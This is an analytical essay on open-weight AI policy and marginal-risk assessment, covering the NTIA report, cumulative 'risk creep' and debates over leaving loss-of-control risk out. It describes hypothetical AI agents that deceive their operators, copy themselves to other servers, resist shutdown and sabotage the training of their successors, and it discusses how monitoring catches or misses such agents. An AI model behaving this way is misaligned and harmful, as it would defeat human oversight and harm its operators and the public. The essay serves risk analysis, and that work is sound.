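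Both works are relevant to autonomous AI risk. Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can stay deceptive despite attempts to correct it, although they had planted the deception themselves. METR's work matters for open weights because anyone can make the improvements it studies after a model is released. The NTIA explains neither, so readers would have to look them up to learn that they concern more than malicious users.

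In the summary of risks and benefits, the agency asks whether open weights help safety research more than they introduce "new misuse or control risks". This wording distinguishes control risks from misuse risks, but the agency doesn't define control risks here or assess them in any of the preceding chapters. It leaves the question unanswered, along with similar ones about weapons, hacking and discrimination.

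A few smaller mentions appear among the recommendations:

- The government could track "the ability of AI agents to manipulate the external environment" as an indicator of risk.
- Research should address "risks of human deception", which could mean people deceiving each other with AI or models deceiving people.
- The government should keep a portfolio of risk cases that includes "unlikely risks".
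- Tests of models should look at how they interact with people. The endnote that seems to belong to this point, misplaced by a slip in the numbering, cites the Machiavelli benchmark, which uses text-based games to measure whether agents behave unethically in pursuit of rewards.

The report also mentions loss of control in an endnote about the law. Some commenters argued that publishing weights is a form of speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The NTIA writes that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if it rested on what a model does rather than on what it expresses, and gives a model's "demonstrated capability to evade human control" as an example. However, the agency says almost nothing about when the government would need a restriction on these grounds.

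### Alignment research on the side of benefits

The NTIA treats alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals people intend, as a benefit of openness. It points out that Llama 2 enabled research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI had introduced the underlying mechanism but keeps its most capable models closed, so outsiders needed open weights to study the mechanism in detail. The NTIA expects that open models "will likely help the AI community grapple with future alignment issues".

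This expectation is reasonable, but the agency adds that, as models develop, policymakers should weigh this benefit against the possibility that open weights let some developers disregard good safety practice or regulations, which could set off a race to the bottom.

But the report treats the benefits and risks of open models for AI alignment unequally. The NTIA counts help with future alignment problems as a likely benefit of open models, but considers the subject too immature to discuss whether open models could make those problems more dangerous. The report therefore has no estimate of harm to weigh against that benefit.

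The imbalance probably had only a small effect on the overall conclusion, because the NTIA did not calculate a total and gave much more space to competition, innovation and other kinds of research. The imbalance also does not show that the net effect on alignment is negative.

### Collect, evaluate, act

*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a summary on the NTIA's website, lists the three policies the agency considered. The government could restrict the availability of weights, monitor models and prepare to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness. The agency chose monitoring. It advised against restrictions "at this time" but wanted to keep the option of restricting certain classes of models in the future.

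The plan has three parts. First, the government would collect evidence by encouraging audits, or requiring them where appropriate, and by funding research. It would also keep the portfolio of risk cases, each with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. Second, officials would evaluate the evidence against the thresholds and track how closely open models were following closed ones. Third, if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could restrict access to weights or intervene elsewhere. Better email filters, for instance, might counter phishing more effectively than limits on models.

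The NTIA says the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. In practice, this favored open release, because developers could go on publishing weights in the meantime. The agency defended that result by arguing that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the matter. In the web version of its risk chapter, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it adds that deep uncertainty sometimes makes "epistemic humility the wisest course of action".

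Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo praised the report for "embracing openness", while NTIA head Alan Davidson stressed its call for more active monitoring, according to FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*.

The plan could have covered loss of control without any change to its structure, because the portfolio was meant to include unlikely but severe risks. However, officials can only tell that a risk has crossed a threshold if someone has chosen an indicator and set the threshold. Agents' ability to manipulate their environment was a possible indicator, but the NTIA did not link it to a risk case or suggest what level should cause concern.

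The NTIA also admits that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the models in question were public. For many kinds of misuse, governments can still act against the people responsible or protect the likely targets. They could take some of these steps against a runaway agent too, but the weights would stay in circulation, and another careless user could start a new copy.

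### The policymaking runway

The agency proposed to address this timing problem by monitoring closed models. It expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years, so tests of closed models could give early warning. It called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during that period, because once an open model has an ability, it may be impossible to remove that ability completely from circulation.

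Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was shrinking. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, while Llama 2 took about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. EleutherAI, another developer of open models, said that progress depended mostly on funding, which a few wealthy backers could withdraw at any time.

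The lag between closed and open models could help the government prepare for autonomous AI risk. If testers found that a closed model could copy itself to another computer and keep running there, the government would have some warning before an open model could do the same. It could use those months to set rules for companies that rent out computing power, or to decide that developers should not publish models with this ability.

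But the method has two weaknesses here. It depends on someone testing closed models for the ability to evade control, and the NTIA proposed no such test. It also measures what models can do, whereas the danger depends partly on how they tend to behave. If a closed model never resists shutdown in tests, officials still learn little about how an open model of equal ability will behave after thousands of people have fine-tuned it in different ways.

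### A worked example about weapons

In an appendix, the NTIA works through one risk case to show how officials might reach a decision. The risk is that models enable more people to make a weapon, which raises the chance that someone in the United States makes and uses one. Officials would track how much education a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. They would then look up the possible responses in a grid.

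| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
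| Specialist supplier, light regulation | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | no action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | no action | no action |

In the grid, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models with certain kinds of data. For example, if someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with supplies anyone can legally order from a specialist, the government should consider restricting either the models or the supplies.

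The only case that the NTIA worked out in the grid is about weapons, and both of its indicators describe a human attacker. This does not show that the agency meant to ignore other risks, because it offers the grid to illustrate a method and says that experts in each subject should write the real cases.

Endnote 7 names two conditions, abilities and permissions, that could serve as the indicators for a second grid. Abilities might range from an agent that cannot reliably book a flight to one that can copy itself and hide, and permissions from a sealed test environment to a company's servers and bank account. If an agent had great ability but few permissions, the sensible response might be to keep its permissions limited by regulating which systems a business may connect to it. If any careless user could supply the permissions, as with a downloaded model, restricting the weights might be the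 only remaining response.

Such a grid would have been rough in 2024, because nobody had good measurements for the more dangerous end of either scale. The weapons grid has a similar weakness, because the NTIA did not explain how evaluators should decide that a model had brought a weapon within reach of an average adult. It said only that they could begin by testing the leading models and asking experts.

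### After the order

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA published its report. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models, which listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and hacking, lost its official standing.

The monitoring plan was a recommendation that the new administration had no obligation to follow. The NTIA had not assigned the portfolio to a particular agency or set a start date. It had also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Some of the evidence was to come from safety test results that another section of the same order required developers of certain dual-use models to give the government. The revocation ended that requirement as well.

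One part of the plan, model testing by the US AI Safety Institute, survived in a different form. The NTIA had expected the institute to test leading models before and after release, which would have helped officials foresee what open models would soon be able to do. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, and it still evaluates models, including open ones such as GLM-5.2 after their release. Agencies that had worked on weapons and hacking long before the order also continued to do so, and the NTIA had advised deferring to such agencies in their own fields. No long-established agency handled loss of control, so the plan's loss of backing probably set back government work on that danger more than work on the other two.

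## How the choice of baseline changes the measured autonomous risk

The NTIA's monitoring plan lost its backing in January 2025, but assessors can still use the report's definition of marginal risk, which is more exact than that of Kapoor and colleagues. The NTIA counts a risk of publishing weights as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open models than with closed models of the same kind.
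- It is greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and AI models too small to fit the presidential order's definition.
- It comes from weights that developers have yet to publish, over and above the risk from weights people can already download.

The agency wanted to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

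Risk counts as marginal only if it exceeds all three baselines, so the highest baseline determines the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new open model carries a risk of 10, a comparable closed model 4, older technology 1, and the open models already in circulation 9. The marginal risk is then 1. An assessor who compared the new model only with closed ones would report 6.

None of the conditions mentions misuse, so autonomous AI risk could qualify. But the three baselines affect it differently from misuse.

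### Compared with closed models

Closed models can be misaligned too. Z.ai offers GLM-5.3 through its own service and has also published the weights. If the two versions have the same weights, they have the same goals until somebody fine-tunes one of them. An assessor who uses the hosted version as the baseline and examines only the model will therefore find that releasing the weights adds no risk.

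That subtraction leaves out what happens after a model misbehaves. A rough formula includes it:

expected uncontained failures = deployments × chance of a serious misaligned act × chance that nobody stops it

A deployment here is one person or business running the model as an agent for, say, a year. A failure is uncontained if nobody steps in before it does serious damage.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance of a failure, meaning a serious misaligned act, so that about 10 failures occur. If the model is closed, and the developer, the customer and others together stop 99% of failures, the expected number of uncontained failures is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the model is open and people stop only 90%, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. The open model causes ten times as many uncontained failures even though the two models are equally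 misaligned.

Nobody has reliable figures for either percentage, but there is reason to expect them to differ. An open-weight download lacks the filters, identity checks and monitoring that come with a closed model. Tse and colleagues discuss these safeguards mainly as defences against malicious users, but filters and monitoring could also catch a misbehaving agent.

The gap may also be much smaller than in the example. Tse and colleagues say that providers of closed models have only a limited view of what customers do with them. The NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The owners of those data centres can switch off an agent whether or not its weights are open.

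Publishing weights can also change the other two terms. The number of deployments may rise, because some organisations will run a model only on their own machines. The chance of a misaligned act could rise or fall. Tse and colleagues say that fine-tuning by the public makes models less predictable, and they list misalignment among the sources of harm that open release expands. This is hard to reconcile with their decision to leave out loss of control, although their argument only gives a reason to expect an effect and does not show that there is one.

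Outside research on published weights could reduce the chance of a misaligned act. If 100 of the 1,000 users switch from the closed model to the open one, expected uncontained failures rise from 0.1 to 0.19. If research on the open weights then halves the chance of a misaligned act in both models, the total drops to 0.095, just below the original 0.1. But if all 1,000 users had switched, the same research would leave the total at 0.5. Whether openness raises or lowers expected failures therefore depends on how many people use the open model as well as on what researchers learn from it.

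### Compared with older technology

Using a search engine as the baseline can remove most of the measured misuse risk, because a search engine may give the same help. But search engines don't act without a user, so this baseline hardly reduces the measured risk from autonomous AI.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls the risks of autonomous behaviour "entirely novel" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It says they lack established assessment frameworks and contrasts them with weapons and cyberattacks, which have historical precedents. The nearest thing to a precedent is probably the computer worm, but an ordinary worm follows fixed instructions and can't make a new plan when somebody blocks it.

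Small AI models are a more useful baseline. The NTIA gives the example of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which people can also run as agents. An assessor could tell a small model and a large one to stop working, then compare how often each continued.

Subtracting this baseline therefore removes almost none of the autonomous AI risk. The Frontier Model Forum counts the creation of an entirely new category of risk as one way a model can raise marginal risk. But novelty also makes the risk hard to estimate. The forum notes that nuclear engineers can work from records of component failure rates, while AI developers rely mostly on qualitative judgements and expert consultation. If an assessor enters zero because no number is available, the assessment leaves out a risk whose lack of precedent should have increased the marginal risk.

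### Compared with weights already published

The NTIA compares new open models with old ones because a restriction works best on models that developers have not yet published. If people can already download a model that copies itself to other machines, withholding a second one with the same ability will not remove the first. This comparison is the right one for a decision about a single release.

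Once a developer publishes a model, it becomes part of the baseline for assessing the next one. Suppose, for illustration, that each release adds 5% to the total autonomous risk at that point, and that assessors accept any increase below 10%. Every release would then pass, even as the total risk kept growing.

| Number of releases | Risk compared with just before the latest release | Risk compared with the start |
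|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 1.05 times | 1.28 times |
| 10 | 1.05 times | 1.63 times |
| 15 | 1.05 times | 2.08 times |
| 20 | 1.05 times | 2.65 times |

If assessors approve 20 releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the previous release, the risk ends up at 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65 times its original level. A stricter limit on each release may not help, because 40 releases that each add 2.5% multiply the risk by about 2.69. *marginal risk is bs*, an undated post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that in AI development generally, a developer can reduce the marginal risk of every step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace.

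The example leaves out the fact that new models partly replace old ones, so a better-aligned replacement could lower the total risk. In the example, each release also adds 5% of the current risk. If each added 5% of the original risk instead, 20 releases would double the total.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by comparison with closed models and other technologies. But Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 edition that small increases from successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, even if each seems acceptable. Tse and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem "risk creep".

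Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that AI developers did not consistently say which baseline they used, and warned that post-AI baselines could let cumulative risk become unacceptable while every model looked safe.

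The NTIA's conditions include both pre-AI and post-AI baselines. Risk is measured against the highest baseline, so the post-AI baseline will increasingly determine the result as published models become more dangerous.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum says it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. It also can't show which release to stop. Even if the risk has doubled since 2023, withholding the next model might achieve very little. The increase from one release is more useful for deciding whether to allow that release, but a government deciding whether such releases can continue for years needs to know the total increase.

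### One dangerous model or two

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* why comparison with existing models makes more sense for misuse than for autonomous AI. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, and were studying company safety policies rather than open release in particular.

If a capable model without safeguards is already available, a second one may add little for a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, because the terrorist needs only one. Williams and colleagues say that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both together. Although they consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely, the argument still has some force.

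Using existing models as the baseline is much less justified for loss of control than for misuse, because every additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, two such models could double that chance. If the risks are independent, the chance is 1.99% for two models and about 18% for 20. The models might also increase each other's risk, for instance by exchanging code and strategies after escaping.

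This multiplication can overstate the danger, as *marginal risk is bs* acknowledges in a footnote. One reason is that a catastrophe can happen only once. In a comment on the post, a reader imagines developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and has a 10% chance of having aligned its AI. With two developers the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%. The third adds less than three percentage points because the first two have already made disaster very likely. When each risk is around 1%, the overstatement is tiny.

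The risks are also not independent, because developers use similar technology. If the 1% comes from doubt about whether that technology is safe at all, two models might either both fail or both be fine, and the chance that at least one fails stays close to 1%.

Open models are especially likely to fail together. Tse and colleagues note that a few published models underlie a large share of applications, so one unresolved flaw can cause failures in many places at once. In the earlier example, 1,000 deployments of an open model produced one expected uncontained failure. If the deployments either all have a flaw or all lack it, the expected number can still be one, but with a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 100. The average doesn't show this difference, though society would probably find 100 simultaneous failures much harder to deal with than 100 spread over many years.

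### Open releases and the safeguards on closed models

Published weights can change the closed baseline itself. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that reasons this way might lower its own safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

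Microsoft compares a new model's abilities with those of currently available tools, including open-weight models. Google DeepMind said it might adjust how securely it guards a model's weights if publicly available models with weaker security had much the same abilities. OpenAI set stricter terms for lowering its own safeguards. It would have to confirm rigorously that another developer had released such a model, find that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

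Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements well, because a company often doesn't know what safeguards its rivals have. They also warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for everyone.

In the formula, weaker safeguards on closed models would make an open release look less risky. Suppose that after the release, the closed developer relaxes its monitoring, so that people stop 95% of its model's failures instead of 99%. Expected uncontained failures from 1,000 closed deployments rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The open model still causes 1, so the measured difference between open and closed shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5 only because the closed model has become more dangerous. An assessor can avoid this mistake by using the closed model's safeguards from before the release as the baseline.

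Anthropic's policy is one attempt to account for total risk. An earlier version let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), say that relying on this clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that the marginal increase was small even when it wasn't. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its implied commitment to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), complained that Anthropic no longer ruled out releasing potentially unsafe models if someone else had done so first. Williams and Freund were also concerned at first, but came to see the rewrite more favourably because it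 was more candid and required more reporting.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's share of the total risk is limited. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high but goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it must explain how that comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. These rules make it harder to present a small share of a large risk as a small risk, though they don't prevent a bad decision. Assessors of open-weight models could adopt the same practice by reporting the total risk alongside the marginal risk.

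### Operators who do not want control

The example assumed that people stop 90% of an open model's failures. A stronger version of the argument against open release is that nobody can rely on any such figure, because it depends on who runs the model.

Most research on keeping control of AI assumes that the operator wants control. It covers which precautions are enough, how to test whether a model is deceiving the people who run it, and how closely they need to watch it. Companies and governments racing each other may skip some precautions, but they still have the money and motive to take others. Anyone with the hardware can run an open model, including people who never look at the logs and people like ChaosGPT's creator. Better control methods don't reduce the risk from models whose operators don't use them.

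A few careless operators could greatly increase the risk. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 people running an open model stop 99% of failures, and the other 10 stop none. The 990 account for about 0.1 expected uncontained failures, and the 10 account for another 0.1. The careless 1% therefore double the risk, which a survey of typical users would miss.

Closed models have careless customers too, but there the developer provides a second pair of eyes.

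However, the formula counts every failure equally, although some would be far worse than others. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of catastrophic sabotage by misaligned AI to apply mainly to systems used extensively inside major AI companies. Such systems might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about whether they are safe. A hobbyist's agent has no comparable access. Open release could therefore cause most of the uncontained failures even if the worst one is most likely to occur in a closed laboratory.

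### Alexander's case that the added takeover risk is limited

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that open weights add little to the risk of AI takeover, though he accepts that no developer can permanently align an open model. He counts himself among the people who worry about existential risk from AI, but calls himself neutral on open weights. He was writing in August, a month after a large group of companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open weights.

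He starts from the claim that nobody, including the big companies, currently knows how to align AI. He concludes that hobbyists with open models would not be making a safe situation unsafe.

He then supposes that the companies do succeed. Closed models lead the best open ones by about six months, and he expects that lead to continue. Aligned closed models could use the time to warn people, prepare for dangerous open models and work out a strategy. He thinks defenders would have the advantage over attackers even after that. He finds criminal misuse of open weights more troubling.

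Alexander assesses marginal risk by comparing the danger from open models with what closed models would do anyway. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues, he includes takeover, counting the extra harm from autonomous AI (*A* in the earlier sum of benefits and harms) but judging it to be limited. Someone can therefore include autonomous AI risk and still tolerate open release, as long as the assumptions about closed models hold.

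#### Closed models that are neither aligned nor out of control

Alexander considers two situations, one in which nobody can align AI and one in which the leading companies can. AI developers could spend a long time between the two, with models they can't fully trust but watch closely enough to catch most failures. The illustrative closed model, with a 1% chance of a serious misaligned act and a 99% chance that the act is stopped, is an example. In this middle situation, open release does make things worse, because fewer people watch the model and there are no fully trustworthy AI systems to help with defence.

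His point that closed models are also unaligned is strongest for extremely capable AI. If a system could defeat all monitoring, people would stop none of its failures, and 1,000 deployments would produce 10 uncontained failures whether the weights were open or closed. The point is weaker for agents that people can still catch, such as the runaway agent in the shop example.

#### What six months would allow

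The six-month figure is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues put closed models' lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. But the lead may differ for a specific ability such as evading shutdown. And like the time for policymaking that the NTIA describes, the lead helps only if someone tests closed models for the dangerous ability and reports it.

Reporting could take up much of that time. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a routine report might appear only when an open model was about to catch up. It has also committed to publishing a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose misalignment risks well beyond those it has analysed publicly. That would leave about five months if the company recognised the danger immediately. Governments would then have to agree on a response, and businesses to carry it out.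 The policy is voluntary and applies only to Anthropic.

Alexander's case would be stronger if AI progress sped up while closed models kept their six-month lead, because they would then be further ahead in ability. Aligned closed models might do in weeks what people could not do in years. But faster progress would also leave people less time to check whether the models advising them were really aligned.

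#### Whether defence would have the advantage

Alexander asserts that defenders would have the advantage but says little about why. His best support is a remark that people with an open model can use it but lack the computing power and training to improve on it as a leading laboratory could. A runaway open model would face the same limits unless it could steal or buy a great deal of computing power. Defenders would probably have better models and many more machines to run them on.

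Bengio and colleagues are less confident. They say the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, and report little concrete evidence that societal resilience measures work against AI-related harms. Their table of these measures has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation, but none for loss of control. The closest entry, in a general row, is keeping people involved so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly.

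Better passwords and quicker security fixes would make computers harder for both hackers and runaway agents to break into. They would do less against an agent whose owner had already given it the passwords. To stop that agent, an aligned defender would need permission to watch or interrupt other people's systems, which many private owners would refuse.

The defenders would also need to succeed repeatedly. A six-month lead gives them time to prepare for one generation of open models, but the next generation arrives while copies of the last are still running. If each release adds slightly more risk than the defenders can remove, the total grows as it did over the 20 releases, even if closed models keep their lead.

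## Whether calling the risk speculative justified leaving it out

Scott Alexander counted an AI takeover among the possible harms of open weights and judged the extra risk limited. Kapoor and colleagues left takeover out, and the only reason their footnote gives is that such scenarios are speculative. The NTIA also used the word "speculative" in its endnote, but added that the agents of 2024 could not do complex or open-ended tasks and that people gave them few permissions.

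Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, made a much fuller argument later in 2024, in an essay about forecasts of human extinction. Their argument is a good reason not to ban things based on a guess, but a much weaker reason to leave a risk out of an assessment. The NTIA's two factual premises have also since weakened.

### The case for leaving it out

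Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that officials in a liberal democracy owe people reasons that someone with different beliefs could accept before taking a freedom away. One of their examples is restricting open models, which would make the people and companies who benefit from these models give them up. The only reason officials could offer them is an estimate of a future danger.

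Narayanan and Kapoor then ask what could support such an estimate. Car insurers use records of past accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which the two consider useless for this purpose. A reliable theory could substitute for records. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of AI progress and how governments will respond to it.

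That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
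| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Track records can't show whom to believe, because someone with an excellent record on elections could be wildly wrong about extinction without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. But few events are that rare, and the usual scoring rules barely penalize the error. Telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common rule and about a trillion under another.

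They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and at least one popular scoring rule penalizes forecasters far more for underestimating the chance of a rare event that happens than for overestimating the chance of one that doesn't.

Unreliable probability estimates matter because the possible harm is so large. Even a 1% chance of killing billions of people seems to justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping powerful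 AI in few hands creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient and fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

Restricting open-weight models has immediate drawbacks, regardless of what the models might have done later. For example, a hospital that can't download a model has to do without it or send patient data to another company.

An assessor could take this argument further than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and say that leaving out loss of control keeps an assessment to matters people can check. If loss of control is assessed beside phishing and fake images, it may outweigh everything else simply because the imagined harm is so great. The verdict would then depend on the risk with the least evidence behind it.

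### A high standard for bans, a lower one for assessments

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about extinction, but most autonomous AI risks don't involve extinction. For example, an agent could copy itself to a rented server and run up a small shop's credit card bill. Such failures could happen many times, so companies could count them and insurers could eventually price them. The essay's objections to forecasting unique events don't apply to these harms, yet Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk excludes them along with takeover.

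Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting milestones, such as performance on well-designed tests or economic effects. An agent's ability to copy itself to another computer and keep running is one such milestone.

In a footnote, they say the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" because people who use high estimates to argue for policies that restrict freedom must defend their numbers, while reasons the estimates might be too low are outside the discussion. This rule is fair for deciding on a ban, but assessing a risk doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. Leaving *A*, the extra harm from autonomous AI, out of the sum of benefits and harms has the same effect on the verdict as setting it to zero, an estimate with no better theory or record behind it than 3%.

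A defender of the exclusion can reply that assessments lead to restrictions and that nobody can list every conceivable danger. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments rightly don't worry much about alien invasions. Assessors do need some test for which risks to include. They could ask whether somebody can describe, step by step, how the harm would come about and say what result would count against each step. Some takeover stories would fail this test, but the runaway agent passes it, since researchers can check whether a model can copy itself and whether it keeps working after an order to stop.

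A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate existential risk, nobody can know that restrictions would probably increase it. One possible reply is that we can argue that a policy raises or lowers a risk without estimating the risk's size, and the essay's point about single points of failure is an argument of this kind. But so is the claim that runaway agents are harder to stop when no developer can withdraw the model, and it deserves the same consideration.

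Another reader's comment supports the defenders of marginal risk. Policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the danger, and an overall probability of catastrophe doesn't show this. Even if the AI experts' median of 3% were right, it wouldn't show how much the risk would fall if one company withheld one model.

### Unproven, unquantified or improbable

People call a risk speculative when nobody has seen it happen, when nobody can estimate it reliably, or when they think it is unlikely. An assessor should respond differently in each case.

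The sensible response to an unproven risk is to test for it, or at least to say what research is needed, as the NTIA did for weapons.

An assessor who can't reliably quantify a risk can still check whether the decision depends on the number. Suppose withholding a model would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits, and the accident it might prevent would cost $100 billion. Withholding is worth it only if it cuts the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point. If informed guesses about the cut range from 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points, the developer should publish and doesn't need a better estimate. If the accident would cost $10 trillion, the break-even point is 0.01 percentage points, which is inside the range, so the decision does depend on the missing number.

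A claim that a risk is improbable needs support like any other probability estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths caused by AI so far would probably produce a very low risk of extinction, but only for current technology. We would learn little from it about the future systems that people fear. The lack of past disasters is therefore weak support for a low estimate, though the lack of a reference class is also a problem for high estimates.

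In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might actually be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because nobody doubts that it could happen.

This definition is useful, but it is a poor reason to leave a risk out. Astronomers measured the asteroid's path more closely until they could rule out an impact in 2032. An assessor who followed their example would list loss of control as an open question and say which experiments could help answer it.

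### Proof that comes after the weights are public

Narayanan and Kapoor concede near the start of their essay that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late". This problem is acute for open weights because nobody can recall a published model. The NTIA explained that the evidence tends to come late because most research on what these models can do uses models that developers have already released. Such research provides a baseline but can't measure in advance what a future release will add.

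The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights is a reason for caution, but every publication is irreversible, so this alone would justify never publishing anything. A delay makes sense only if somebody will use the time to learn something. Outside researchers often need the weights to do that work, so withholding a model leaves most of the research to the developer's own staff. Anyone arguing for a delay should specify which test the developer will run, how long it will take and what result would permit release.

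The NTIA hoped that closed models would provide early warning, which is a good reply to the worry that proof would come too late. Something like that warning came in July 2026.

### Benefits on the strength of "could"

The NTIA cited future benefits without requiring proof of them, writing that open weights "could" strengthen cyber defence, advance safety research and help outsiders audit models. It also admitted that existing evidence gives little support for either the marginal risks or the marginal benefits of future releases.

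A defender of the NTIA could argue that the benefits of open models had a track record in 2024, while loss of control did not. For example, Security-BERT, a fine-tuned open model, detects cyber threats without exposing private data. When people have benefited from a technology many times, it is reasonable to expect that they will again, even without an estimate of how much.

This justifies more confidence in the benefits, but not a different rule for what to discuss. A consistent report would also have discussed loss of control, stated that confidence was low, and listed what evidence was missing.

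### Agents and complex tasks

The NTIA's first premise was that agents could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of this ability, called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on each task six times, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

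A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person new to the project about two hours, not to how long an agent can run unsupervised. Agents that succeed at these tasks usually finish several times faster.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In a later update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

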